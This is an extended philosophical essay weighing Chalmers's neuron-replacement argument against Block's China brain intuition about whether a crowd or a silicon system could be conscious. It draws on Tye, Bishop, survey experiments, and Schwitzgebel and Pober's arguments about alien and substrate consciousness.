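If a neuron can have a functional duplicate, the duplicate need not be a chip. Chalmers extends his replacement series to Block's population of people, and then to a single person with a pile of written records. He thinks the same reasoning supports attributing experience to every system in the series.

### From neurons to marks on paper

First, a tiny person replaces each neuron in turn, receiving the signals the neuron would have received and sending the signals it would have sent. When the last neuron has been replaced, the head contains a network of people that is "essentially equivalent to the population controlling a robot". For readers who object to tiny people, Chalmers moves them outside the head, makes them normal size and gives them radios. He needs this version because his argument is about what is naturally possible, and a human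 body, with its trillions of cells, could not fit in the space of one neuron.

Next, one person takes over a colleague's job as well as their own and keeps a written record of each neuron's state. Others then do the same. If the workforce halves in each round, 37 rounds reduce 86 billion people to one, who works through the records alone.

The clerk must write the next states in a fresh column while reading only from the current one, as the toy system of three lamps shows. Suppose lamps A and B are both on, so that at the next tick B should go off, C should come on and the bell should ring. If the clerk changed B's entry first and then used the new entry to work out C, they would find A on and B off, and the bell would stay silent. With separate columns, each new mark depends on the old marks as each lamp depended on the other lamps, except that the influence now passes through the clerk.

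Chalmers concludes that if the original causal organization survives, even among marks on paper, the system will have experiences. He does not expect the clerk to have them, since the clerk is only "a sort of causal facilitator". Asking the clerk, or one citizen in the China Brain, whether anything hurts would therefore not show whether the whole system is in pain.

### What changes on the way

Giving each person more than one neuron to update reduces the number of people needed but makes each update of the whole brain take longer. The table uses the earlier assumptions that a person needs one second to update one neuron and that each update of the whole brain covers a millisecond of its activity.

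| People | Neurons per person | Time for one update | Time for one second of brain activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86 billion | 1 | 1 second | 17 minutes |
| 1.4 billion | 61 | 1 minute | 17 hours |
| 1 million | 86,000 | 1 day | 2.7 years |
| 1 | 86 billion | 2,700 years | 2.7 million years |

Even the fastest of these crowds is a thousand times slower than a brain. This is a problem for swapping neurons directly for people. A signal that should reach the remaining neurons within a millisecond would take a second, so the hybrids between brain and crowd would not work as brains do.

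The series can avoid this problem by going through silicon. The surgeon first replaces every neuron with a chip that runs at normal speed. An engineer then gradually slows the chips down, along with the signals from the body. Once the silicon brain runs a thousand times slower, people can replace the chips one at a time without delaying anything. If experience faded during the slowdown, some slow subject would be in Joe's position, judging that the uniforms looked vivid while barely seeing them. The fading qualia argument can therefore deal with speed, but on this route the series reaches the crowd only if a chip can do a neuron's job.

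Another difference is that every citizen has a mind, while chips presumably feel nothing. If minds in the parts prevented experience in the whole, as Putnam's stipulation about pain implies, replacing the citizens with clockwork boxes that followed the same rules should remove the obstacle. But people who find a conscious crowd absurd would probably find a conscious warehouse of boxes at least as absurd. The citizens' feelings also don't affect how the system works, since bored and fascinated citizens send the same signals as long as they follow their instructions.

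The final stage changes the timing within each update. Billions of neurons are active at once in a brain, but the clerk's pages change one mark at a time. Chalmers's definition of functional organization doesn't cover this difference, because it includes only how each component's next state depends on earlier states. Someone who identifies experience with a pattern of activity across the whole brain could object that this pattern never occurs in the pages, which only describe it.

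Chalmers can give the same answer whether critics say the population lacks experience because it is slow, because its parts are conscious or because it works one step at a time. If such a change eliminates experience but can be made gradually without altering the subject's judgments, then either someone along the way is like Joe or experience vanishes at a single step. By his definition, all these changes affect only what realizes the organization. A critic who thinks one of them does more than that would have to explain why it leaves nobody in Joe's position.

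### Does the argument prove too much?

Mogensen asks whether it is really plausible that a system of people with walkie-talkies, or beer cans and string, would be conscious if it had the right organization. The extended series shows only that the crowd has experience if experience can neither fade unnoticed nor vanish suddenly. A reader who is more certain that marks on paper feel nothing can reject that condition and conclude that a rational subject somewhere along the series loses experience without being able to tell.

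That conclusion would also weaken the case for conscious silicon. Chalmers rules out fading in Joe by appealing to a general principle about rational, unimpaired subjects, and one counterexample anywhere in the series would refute it. Someone who accepts that Robot has experience but denies that the clerk's pages do therefore has to restrict the principle. They might say that our evidence for it comes from human beings, and that a silicon brain resembles a human brain more than a pile of paper does. But a defender of the biological view can use the same reasoning to trust the principle more for neurons than for chips.

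An argument proves too much when it commits its defender to something the defender has to reject. Chalmers accepts that a crowd or a system of paperwork could be conscious, so his argument doesn't prove too much by implying either. But he denies that a recording could be conscious, and critics have tried to show that his reasoning implies this too.

### Tye's divided verdict

Phillips reports that in *Blockheads!* (2019) Michael Tye judged that someone would stay conscious if chips replaced their neurons one by one, and that Block's colonist made of particle people would also be conscious, but that the homunculi head would not. Tye concluded that function alone does not determine experience and that history also matters. The first two subjects began as ordinary people, while the homunculi head is a crowd that Block's officials assembled for an hour.

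Tye tries to support this verdict by comparing the crowd to a large corporation, which he thinks literally has a mind but has feelings only metaphorically. He adds that "surely" there would be no issue in flaying the artificial body while the system was running, and that it would hardly be tragic if the body fell into a coma. These remarks are not independent evidence, because anyone who thought the system felt pain would object to the flaying.

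The theory behind the appeal to history, which Pautz and Stoljar associate with Tye's chapter, is that evolutionary history determines what our experiences represent. If what an experience is like depends on what it represents, a newly assembled crowd might lack experience because its states do not yet represent anything.

But Tye's three cases leave out the crowd at the end of Chalmers's series. That crowd also began as an ordinary person, and if a person's history can survive when chips replace neurons, it can presumably survive when citizens do. The history view then implies that this crowd is conscious and that an identical crowd a government has just assembled is not, even though both would complain of the same headache in the same words. The four claims would no longer conflict, because the crowd without experience would not be the one at the end of the series.

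Chalmers can answer by varying history in small steps too. He could describe a series of systems with the same organization, in which a growing share of the parts comes from a newly built copy and the rest from the original person. In the middle system, half of the parts would have the right history. If its experience had faded because the other half lacked that history, it would be as wrong about its experience as Joe is about his.

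Block agrees with Tye that the crowd feels nothing, but his reason, as quoted by Pautz and Stoljar, is that "it lacks the biological mechanisms that underlie phenomenology". He does not accept Tye's case for the silicon patient, and Phillips reports that Block counted ten variants of the word "plausibility" in it. Block also attributes to both Tye and Chalmers the idea that people cannot be massively wrong about their experience, and he cites stroke patients who deny their paralysis as evidence against it. Elsewhere in the same book, though, he denies that we have any conception of how to find out whether such a crowd is conscious, which is hard to reconcile with his unqualified answer to Tye.

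According to Pautz and Stoljar, Block bases his biological theory partly on neuroscience. He quotes Daniel Dennett's remark that the field's recent history has been "a series of triumphs for the lovers of detail", since the geometry of connections, the location of chemical modulators and the rhythms of firing have all turned out to matter. Block takes these findings as a sign that consciousness depends on the brain's biology, though Dennett does not. But these details affect how the brain's parts interact, so Chalmers can include them in the brain's functional organization. They are a reason to copy the brain more closely, but they do not show that the copy has to be alive.

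Tye has since become a panpsychist. In *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Panpsychism* (2023), he proposes that the basic constituents of matter have a simple feature distinctive of consciousness. This feature passes to a larger system's states when they definitely belong to a global workspace of widely shared information. He compares this to graceful dancers, who form a graceful ensemble only if they are arranged in the right way. A crowd that copied a brain neuron by neuron would presumably copy its workspace too, so this condition gives no obvious reason to deny that the crowd has experiences. If history still matters on Tye's newer view, it would have to matter by affecting what the crowd's states represent.

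### Could both intuitions be right?

Phillips suggests a simpler explanation of Tye's verdicts. If the crowd is like a corporation, it shares with us only the causal relations that common sense recognizes, while the silicon patient and the colonist share our whole psychology. That difference would explain, without appeal to history, why only the crowd lacks experience. If the crowd has one person for each neuron, it shares our psychology too, and Phillips sees much less reason to be confident that it feels nothing.

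This suggests a way to reconcile the two thought experiments. Perhaps the China brain intuition is right about crowds that copy a mind coarsely, and the neuron swap intuition is right about systems that copy a brain finely. Claim (1), that even a fine-grained crowd has no experience, would then be false, and people would accept it only because they were picturing a coarser crowd.

The toy system shows how much the grain can matter. An engineer could replace its three lamps with a single dial that had eight positions, one for each combination of lamps, and sixteen rules for moving it. The bell would still ring at every second signal. Block's original crowd is like the dial, because one letter on the satellites gives the state of the whole system, whereas each person in a crowd with one person per neuron has their own state, as each lamp does.

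To use this difference, Chalmers would need a stricter test than the one he states. He asks for a grain fine enough to determine behavior, and the dial completely determines the toy system's behavior. But when he denies that Block's look-up table must be conscious, he relies on the idea that systems with the same behavior can differ in their judgments. The grain must therefore be fine enough to preserve judgments, and it is unclear which crowds that would exclude.

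The psychological duplicate is the hardest case, because Block grants that it has beliefs. If it has all of a person's beliefs, including those about their own experience, a gradual series that preserves these beliefs might connect it to the neural duplicate. Chalmers could then argue that experience would not fade along this series either. The reconciliation avoids this argument only for crowds too coarse to make the judgments about experience that Joe gets wrong.

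The reconciliation also fails for anyone who doubts that the crowd is conscious for reasons unrelated to grain. In 1978 Block lost his intuition when he imagined little men simulating individual neurons, which fits the reconciliation well. But his reply to Tye, that the crowd lacks the right biological mechanisms, applies equally to a crowd of any grain, so on that view he and Chalmers still disagree about the same system.

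### Replacing the parts with recordings

Suppose a government runs a crowd in which each citizen plays the part of one neuron, and logs every signal that each citizen sends. It then resets the crowd to its starting state and supplies the same inputs again, but this time one citizen switches off their receiver and reads their earlier signals from a script. The other citizens do the same, one by one, until everyone is reading from a script. At every stage the crowd sends the same signals at the same moments, and the artificial body makes the same remarks about the basketball game. Yet the final crowd seems to compute nothing, since it would send the same signals even if the inputs were different.

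Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, used a series of this kind against Chalmers. Bishop imagines a robot whose program copies the fine-grained organization of a conscious being, and which reports the color of a red square in front of it. Because the input is fixed in advance, the program follows only one path. Bishop then deletes the paths not taken, one branching point at a time. In the end the robot can go through only one sequence of states, which is the same sequence it went through before the deletions.

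One can do the same to the toy system. If only one signal arrives all morning, A and B are never on together, so lamp C never comes on. The person in charge of C could go home without changing anything that happens. But the system would no longer count signals, because the bell would not ring if a second signal arrived.

If the first robot sees bright red and the last does not, some deletion must have changed the robot's experience, even though the deleted instructions were never going to run. Bishop finds it implausible that their mere presence could matter and concludes that the clockwork robot must have the same experience as the original.

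Bishop then extends the conclusion to almost everything, using a construction from Hilary Putnam. If a machine cycles through three states and a car's odometer counts from one to six, we can let counts one and four stand for the machine's first state, two and five for its second, and three and six for its third. The odometer then goes through the same sequence as the machine. Bishop infers that if running a program were enough for experience, any open physical system would have that experience too. He treats this as a reason to reject functionalism.

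The step from recordings to odometers is the weaker part of the argument. A scripted crowd still has billions of separate parts, each in its own state at each moment, whereas the odometer has a single sequence of counts that we can label as we please. Someone could therefore accept that a recording is conscious without accepting that an odometer is. But even the recording is a problem for Chalmers, because his definition of functional organization excludes it.

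### Does Chalmers's answer save the argument?

Chalmers answers that scripting gradually destroys the system's beliefs instead of leaving them false. This answer relies on counting what a system would do in other circumstances as part of its organization. In the passage Mallah quotes, Chalmers admits that it may be hard to see how unused possibilities could affect experience, but adds that "it's hard to see how any physical property can affect consciousness."

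Bishop had tried to block this reply with another example. Suppose a fault freezes the robot's image store, so that it always holds a picture of a red square. The robot is no longer sensitive to what is in front of it, but its program runs as usual on the stored picture, and it presumably still experiences red, as a person might in a hallucination. Chalmers accepts that such a robot could be conscious. He points out that its cognitive processes would still respond to different signals if they received them, as a blind person's do, whereas nothing in a fully scripted system responds to anything.

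Another objection is that facts about what would have happened are not physical, so a physicalist cannot say that experience depends on them. The talk *counterfactual computational vehicles of consciousness* attributes this conclusion to Bishop and rejects it. The toy system suggests that the conclusion is wrong, because whether the bell would ring at a second signal depends on an ordinary physical fact, whether someone is sitting beside lamp C.

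Bishop's stronger point is that the person beside lamp C has nothing to do. Chalmers treats the idle backup circuit in his head as irrelevant to his experience. He can distinguish the two cases, since the idle circuit would do nothing whatever signals arrived, while the person would act if a second signal came. But an engineer could blur this distinction by giving the scripted crowd a supervisor who would make everyone start listening again if any signal departed from the script. Tim Maudlin described a machine of this kind in 1989. While the supervisor is on duty, the crowd would respond correctly to other inputs, even if none ever arrive. If counterfactual structure determines whether the crowd has experience, the crowd might gain experience when the supervisor arrives and lose it when the supervisor leaves, even though the supervisor never intervenes.

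The answer also has trouble with systems that are only partly scripted. Suppose the citizens who stand in for the visual cortex read from scripts while everyone else goes on listening. Mallah's objection relies on this kind of case, because the subject still judges that the uniforms look bright red. If color experience has gone, the subject is badly wrong. Chalmers could call this subject impaired, because it would still have reported red if the team had come out in green. That fairly distinguishes it from Joe, who would have noticed the change.

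But an operator could also switch the visual region back and forth between listening and reading while the rest of the system kept receiving the same signals. If color experience came and went with the switch, the subject would not notice, even just after the region had started listening again and nothing was impaired. This is close to the dancing qualia that Chalmers finds incredible.

He would do better to say that the partly scripted subject still sees red. Organizational invariance allows this because it gives a sufficient condition for experience, not a necessary one. The scripted region would be like Bishop's frozen image store, supplying fixed signals to a system that could still respond to different ones. Experience would disappear only as the scripts reached the parts that make judgments about it, so nobody in the series would be massively mistaken about their experience.

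This option makes the experience of red depend heavily on the parts of the system that judge it and much less on the visual cortex. Chalmers assumed the opposite when he suggested that a small patch of visual cortex might be responsible for most of color experience, so that a surgeon could invert someone's colors in a single step. He can give up that suggestion, but his dancing qualia argument would then have to allow somewhat larger inversions.

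Mallah also thinks that opponents of functionalism can use Chalmers's answer. If beliefs can fade as a system loses its sensitivity to other inputs, they might also fade as it loses its living cells, and Joe would then have no false beliefs. But the two cases are not quite parallel. A scripted system cannot answer a new question or change its mind in response to new evidence, which is a good reason to deny that it believes anything. Joe can still do both as well as he ever could. An opponent who says that his beliefs have faded anyway has to hold that belief depends on something beyond what a person can think, say and do.

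## Which intuition deserves more trust

Every way of resolving the conflict means giving up a claim that seemed obvious, so it matters how far we can trust each intuition. The doubt that the China brain is conscious is a judgment about one strange system. Joe's case is strange too, but the judgment about him applies the general principle that rational, attentive people are not massively wrong about their own experience.

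A principle that has held up in many cases is better evidence than a single intuition, provided that the new case resembles the old ones. The fading qualia argument relies on the principle that people are usually right about their own experiences. People also rely on it when they tell a doctor how much something hurts, and what they say usually fits the injury and the way they behave. But nobody has ever been able to check a judgment that a group felt nothing, so we do not know how often such judgments are right.

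### Would we have the intuitions even if they were false?

Suppose that organizational invariance is true and that a crowd with one person for each neuron is in agony. A visitor would see people listening to radios and following simple rules, just as they would if the crowd felt nothing, and would presumably find its agony equally hard to believe in. The doubt would therefore be almost as common if crowds could suffer as if they could not. We would probably doubt that a mass of neurons could suffer, too, if we did not already know that brains have experiences.

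Suppose organizational invariance is false and someone like Joe could exist. Our evidence for the principle about self-knowledge would not change, because it comes from people with living brains, who would judge their own experience as well as they do now. We would therefore still accept the principle, and Joe would still seem incredible.

The replacement intuition therefore does poorly on this test too, though not as poorly. If a regularity holds in every known case, we have some reason to expect it in a new one, unless the new case differs in a way that matters. So the intuition should carry some weight with people who have no opinion about silicon, but much less with those who already suspect that living tissue matters.

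### Changing the description

Block's crowd controls an artificial body, and our verdict on the same system may depend on whether we picture the body or the crowd. The body winces and complains like a person with a headache, while a billion citizens watching a letter displayed on a satellite seem more like participants in an odd public event.

We can also imagine shrinking the citizens to the size of cells, speeding them up a thousandfold and packing them into a skull. If the crowd then seems more likely to have experiences, its size and speed were influencing our intuition. Neither side has much reason to think size and speed matter, because the citizens still depend on one another in the same pattern and still lack the chemistry of synapses. Block's own doubt became less clear when he imagined little men who each simulated one neuron. That may have been reasonable, because this crowd was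 also a closer copy of a brain.

People usually describe the neuron swap as one patient's long operation, but Chalmers needs only a series of systems, which could be a thousand separate bodies. In that version, nobody undergoes an operation, so we have no reason to picture ourselves waking up unchanged. This makes the story somewhat less persuasive, although the objection to Joe still applies, because the body in the middle of the series would be as wrong about its experience as the patient would be.

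We can also tell the neuron replacement story backward. Suppose Robot has no experience and engineers replace its chips with living neurons one at a time. Robot begins to see faint pink but still claims, as it always has, to see bright red. This seems less absurd than a person not noticing that their colors are fading, although the intermediate systems are identical in both stories. Part of our reaction to the original story must therefore come from starting with someone whose word we trust.

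### Strangeness, imagery and continuity

Phillips discusses two opposite biases in how people recognize minds. The philosopher Brian McLaughlin had pointed out that a face or a lifelike movement can give the impression of a mind where there is none. Phillips adds that people are also prone to dehumanize others when they focus on differences, so the "sheer otherness" of Block's crowd may bias us against it. His evidence on dehumanizing concerns other human beings, whom we know to have minds. It shows that strangeness can make people overlook a mind, but it doesn't show that the crowd has one.

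The number of citizens also makes the China Brain hard to judge. Nobody can picture a billion people exchanging signals, so we are likely to imagine a few dozen with walkie-talkies and correctly judge that they do not amount to a mind, but neither would a few dozen neurons. The citizens' own minds may distract us too, because when we ask who has the headache, we look for a citizen in pain and find none.

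The replacement intuition may have equally doubtful sources. Chalmers's basketball example encourages readers to imagine the scene from the inside. Anyone who imagines their own colors fading is attending to the fading, so an unnoticed change is hard to imagine from the inside, whether or not such changes can happen. Our failure to imagine one is therefore weak evidence that they can't.

The patient's reports can mislead us too, because we are used to believing people who calmly insist that nothing has changed. Readers may find these reports reassuring even though they are equally likely whether or not the patient's experience has changed, and so are no evidence either way.

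The intuition that experience survives neuron replacement may also come from the sense that a person survives small changes. Joe could be the same person as the original patient and still have lost most of his experience, so his survival does not show that his experience remains. But it is easy to assume that if the patient is still there, his experience is too.

According to *Experimental Philosophy of Consciousness*, Reuter's review of research on how ordinary people think about experience, researchers have argued that people do not attribute conscious states to duplicated hamsters. An exact duplicate would have the same organization and the same kind of living tissue as the original, so organizational invariance and the biological view both imply that it would have the same experiences. People who deny this may do so because the duplicate is a new individual.

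If so, the same habit could help explain both intuitions. The patient in the neuron swap is a continuing individual, while Block's officials assemble the crowd from scratch. Tye's verdicts also fit this pattern. Such a habit would make both intuitions less trustworthy, unless history matters to experience in the way Tye suggests.

### What surveys show

Philosophers often assume that it is common sense to deny feelings to groups. Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz tried to confirm this experimentally, and concluded that people attribute mental states to groups, but not those that require experience. Sytsma and Machery objected that people may simply have been responding to differences in how groups and individuals function and behave. If so, their answers need not reveal any view about which things can have experiences.

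Arico (2010), in *Folk Psychology, Consciousness, and Context Effects*, found a simpler problem. Knobe and Prinz had compared sentences such as "Acme Corp is upset about the court's recent ruling" with sentences such as "Acme Corp is feeling upset." The first sentence not only omits "feeling" but also gives a reason for being upset, so participants might have preferred it because of the added context.

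Arico therefore varied the two features separately and asked people to rate each sentence from 1, "sounds weird", to 7, "sounds natural". Judging by the statistics, there were 61 participants: 29 rated sentences about groups and 32 rated sentences about individuals. Context made a clear difference to the ratings for groups but not for individuals. Mentioning feeling or experiencing made no statistically significant difference, with or without context. At least in this small sample, what people were willing to say about a group depended heavily on how the researcher described its situation.

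In *Collective Emotions*, Wu, Houlihan and colleagues (2025) recruited 150 people and excluded four who finished too quickly. Participants read about either a lawyer or a law firm buying broad patents and using them to threaten small organizations. In one scenario, a lawsuit forced a charity that fought food waste to close, and the lawyer or firm then stopped making claims and began donating to food banks. Participants rated how strongly the lawyer or firm felt each of 15 emotions, such as guilt and pride.

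Across all 15 scenarios, the average ratings for the lawyer and the firm correlated at 0.97. They were also close in absolute terms, so participants did not just attribute weaker versions of the same emotions to the firm. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that everyone finds it absurd that a group could feel anything. However, participants may have been thinking of the firm's employees, or speaking loosely, as people do when they say a company is nervous about its competitors. Wu and colleagues note that they did not ask about bodily reactions such as turning pale, which might have separated the firm from the lawyer more clearly.

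Other experiments bear on the principle about self-knowledge. In one that Reuter describes, participants read about soldiers who are badly wounded but say they feel no pain until the battle is over. Given two options, 70.2 percent said a wounded soldier "has pain but does not feel it", and the rest said he has no pain. In another experiment, 65 percent thought a woman who seemed to feel a pain in her ankle might be hallucinating it.

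Reuter and his colleague Justin Sytsma concluded from these answers that most people think of pain as something in the body, such as the condition of a wounded leg, which the soldier can fail to notice. If so, the answers don't show that most people already accept large errors about experience. Other researchers think the word "pain" has several meanings. A soldier in battle is also distracted, and Chalmers makes an exception for distraction. The results give us reason not to assume that ordinary people share philosophers' views about pain, but they provide no precedent for Joe.

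None of these experiments compares the two thought experiments directly. A useful study would ask the same participants about a neuron replacement and a crowd that both copy a brain at the level of neurons. It could then vary the size and speed of the parts, and whether the story follows a continuing person. The results would show which features drive people's judgments, but not whether those judgments are true.

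### Support from theories of consciousness

An intuition deserves more trust if a theory that does not rely on it leads to the same conclusion. The doubt that a crowd could be conscious has some support of this kind. In *What is it like to be a group agent?*, List (2018) argues tentatively that organizations such as companies, courts and states are agents but have no experiences. He draws on integrated information theory, according to which consciousness depends on how thoroughly a system's parts integrate information into a whole.

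*What it might be like to be a group agent* replies that groups could, at least in principle, integrate information in the way that consciousness seems to require. The China brain is a better candidate than a company because it copies a brain neuron by neuron, so its citizens depend on one another as neurons do. List's reason for doubting that companies are conscious may therefore not apply to it.

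Several other leading theories tend to support Chalmers. Schwitzgebel's *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* (2026) observes that ordinary computers could in principle meet the requirements for consciousness proposed by most leading scientific theories, such as having a global workspace or monitoring their own states. A large enough crowd could meet them too, given enough time. But the evidence for these theories comes from living creatures, so it does not show that function would be enough without living tissue.

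### An example with invented numbers

Likelihood ratios can also help us weigh the two intuitions. Suppose we start with even odds on organizational invariance, and the probability that we would doubt the China brain is conscious is 0.95 if invariance is false and 0.80 if it is true. All the numbers in this example are invented. The likelihood ratio for invariance is 0.80 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.84, so the doubt lowers the probability of invariance only from 50 percent to 46 percent.

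Suppose the probability of finding Joe incredible is 0.90 if invariance is true and 0.30 if it is false. The ratio is 3, so this intuition alone raises the probability of invariance from 50 to 75 percent. If the two intuitions are independent, we can multiply their ratios to get about 2.5, which gives invariance a probability of 72 percent.

This assumes that the replacement intuition is sensitive to the truth. Suppose instead there is a 50 percent chance that it comes entirely from imagery, continuity and the patient's reassuring reports. If it does, we would have it with probability 0.90 whether or not invariance is true. The probability of having it if invariance is false is then the average of 0.30 and 0.90, or 0.60, and the ratio falls from 3 to 1.5.

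| Chance that the replacement intuition is sensitive to the truth | Probability of having it if invariance is false | Probability of invariance, given this intuition alone | Probability of invariance, given both intuitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 0.30 | 75 percent | 72 percent |
| 50 percent | 0.60 | 60 percent | 56 percent |
| 20 percent | 0.78 | 54 percent | 49 percent |
| 0 percent | 0.90 | 50 percent | 46 percent |

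With these numbers, the two intuitions together favor invariance if there is at least a 24 percent chance that the replacement intuition is sensitive to the truth. Someone who trusts the doubt about crowds more will get a different answer. If the probability of having that doubt when invariance is true were 0.40 instead of 0.80, the figure in the second row would fall from 56 percent to 39 percent. If both intuitions come from the same habit of following a continuing individual, they are not independent, so multiplying their ratios is a mistake.

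The replacement intuition still seems to deserve more trust than the doubt about crowds. It applies a principle we have good reason to accept in ordinary cases, while the doubt is a reaction to an unfamiliar system and would probably arise whether or not the system felt anything. But the difference is modest, because someone who suspects living tissue matters has a specific reason to think the principle fails for Joe. So arguments that use neither intuition are worth considering.

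### The argument from alien minds

Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026), in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, call an entity behaviorally sophisticated if it is capable of complex goal-seeking, communication and cooperation. They define these abilities by behavior alone so as not to assume that the entity is conscious. They suppose that such entities evolve independently at least a thousand times in the observable universe, or about once for every billion galaxies.

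Cosmologists assume by default that we do not occupy a special position in the universe, and Schwitzgebel and Pober apply the same idea to consciousness. They argue that if humans were the only conscious species among a thousand that built spaceships and negotiated treaties, we would be inexplicably lucky. In their poker analogy, every hand is improbable, but a royal flush needs explaining in a way an ordinary hand does not. They argue that consciousness is special enough to be like the royal flush, whereas having ten fingers is not.

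In the companion paper *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, Pober and Schwitzgebel use this principle to argue that consciousness does not require our chemistry. They suggest that we would be strikingly lucky if only 2 percent of these species were conscious, but less so if 20 percent were, which would mean at least 200 conscious species. Those species probably don't all share our chemistry. Life on Earth uses a standard set of 20 amino acids, but the same few elements allow about 10⁵⁴ possible sets. Where the main liquid is sulfuric acid instead of water, as in the clouds of Venus, living things might also make wide use of silicon, though probably on a carbon framework.

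One can object that luck is not involved, because only a conscious being can be surprised that it is conscious, however rare consciousness is. Schwitzgebel and Pober respond by defining observers by their behavior, so that humans count as one example drawn from all behaviorally sophisticated species. They concede that if we should instead treat ourselves as an example drawn from the conscious species, the principle cannot be used to infer whether other behaviorally sophisticated species are conscious. The argument is therefore only as strong as the case for defining observers by behavior, and they offer its conclusion as a default that further evidence could overturn.

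The argument does not support the neuron swap. Pober and Schwitzgebel think that "the skeptics have it right" about replacing neurons with silicon, and they allow that humanlike experience might require neurons very much like ours. An alien with a different chemistry would probably also function differently from us, so even if it were conscious, that would not show that our functional isomorphs are conscious. They disagree about computer chips. Pober assumes that a material cannot support consciousness until there is a reason to think it can, while Schwitzgebel sees no reason to rule out chips in particular if they can support sufficiently sophisticated behavior.

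The argument does weaken one reason for doubting that the China brain is conscious. Schwitzgebel imagines, among other aliens, insect-like colonies that are intelligent as a group, and he thinks it plausible that they would be conscious if they planned and cooperated as richly as we do. *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* (2014) argues more generally that materialists who accept consciousness in aliens of very strange forms should also accept it in groups whose members are spread out in space. If that is right, the fact that the China brain is made of separate people does not rule out its being conscious.

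However, Schwitzgebel and Pober do not extend their default to systems designed to imitate conscious beings, and they mention Block's crowd as an example. They compare such systems to the viceroy butterfly, which evolved to look like the toxic monarch. Predators' reactions to monarchs explain the viceroy's colors, so those colors are not good evidence that the viceroy is toxic. In 1978, Block gave a similar reason for not trusting the screams of the crowd's artificial body.

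But the comparison weakens only the inference from behavior to experience, and leaves open whether the crowd is conscious. It also applies less well to a crowd that copies a brain neuron by neuron, because the designers have copied the mechanism that produces human screams as well as the screams. Schwitzgebel and Pober accept that treating two systems alike may again be plausible if they are similar enough inside.

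### Schwitzgebel's challenge to biological views

Schwitzgebel distinguishes two kinds of biological view in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* One holds that computers cannot match some broad ability that consciousness requires, perhaps because the ability depends on metabolism. Defenders of this view have to identify the ability and show that consciousness requires it and that computers could never have it. If frogs are conscious, defenders also have to hold that no computer could ever match a frog in this ability.

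On the other kind of view, a system could have all the broad abilities of a conscious animal and still lack experience because it is made of the wrong material. A defender of claim (1) who grants that a crowd could copy a brain needs a view like this. Schwitzgebel argues that once we accept that aliens with different chemistries could be conscious, we need a reason to accept some materials and exclude others. He also argues that the view makes consciousness less psychologically important than it seems, since two systems could both learn flexibly, describe themselves and make long-term plans even though only one of them had any experience. He does not rule the view out, but he thinks that anyone who asserts it needs to give an argument for it.

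A defender of the biological view can answer the first difficulty by tying consciousness to a more general biological feature. Aliens with different amino acids might still have cells that regulate themselves and influence one another through many chemical processes. Schwitzgebel allows that evolution might always converge on some crucial feature that computer chips lack. This answer fits Carroll's report that Block is willing to accept different chemistries. The biological view could then count hundreds of species with different chemistries as conscious and still exclude the China brain. But nobody has established which feature they would all share or why experience would depend on it.

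The second difficulty has a better answer. A mechanical pump can circulate blood without any living muscle, but the muscle still matters in animals that have hearts. Likewise, experience could help people learn and plan even if chips or crowds could do the same work without it. A defender of the biological view can therefore accept that consciousness has an important psychological role without accepting that everything that fills the role is conscious.

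The comparison between a heart and a pump explains how a crowd could do everything a brain does and feel nothing, but it gives no reason to think the crowd would feel nothing. It assumes that experience is like the heart's muscle, which the pump lacks, rather than the circulation of blood, which the pump maintains just as well.
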